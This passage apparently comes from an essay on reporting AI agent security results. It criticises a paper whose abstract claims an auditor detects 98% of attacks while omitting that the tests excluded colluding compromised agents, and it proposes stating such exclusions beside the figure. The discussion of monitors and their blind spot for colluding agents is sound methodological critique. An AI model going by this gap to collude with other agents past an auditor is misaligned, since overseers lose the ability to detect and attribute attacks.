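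A more restricted agent can do less. Reid and colleagues report that companies commonly restrict agents to fit them into conventional risk assessments, and lose some of the more flexible uses as a result. Narrowing only the analysis avoids this loss, but it leaves the system as exposed as before.

The main objection to excluding threats is that readers forget the exclusions. Laws and colleagues state in their introduction that the compromised agents do not collude. In the abstract, they report that the auditor "detects and correctly attributes 98% of attacks" without repeating that condition, and they do the same in the conclusion. Both sections also omit that the auditor's instructions assume there is an attacker to find. A manager who read only the abstract could easily mistake 98% for a general detection rate.

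Brito and Baquero use the last sentence of their abstract to say which attackers their check doesn't cover, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. We can't tell from two abstracts how often readers are misled, but the risk probably grows as a figure passes from researchers to engineers to managers, because each summary tends to be shorter than the last.

The best remedy is to put the main exclusions in the same sentence as the number, because people copy sentences without the surrounding paragraphs. The auditor's result could read: "In runs with exactly one attacker, an auditor instructed to name a culprit included the attacker among its suspects 98% of the time." This is clumsier than "detects 98% of attacks", but much harder to misuse. When a company has estimated how many attacks fall outside the scope, it should report the range of 93.1% to 98.1% instead of 98%.
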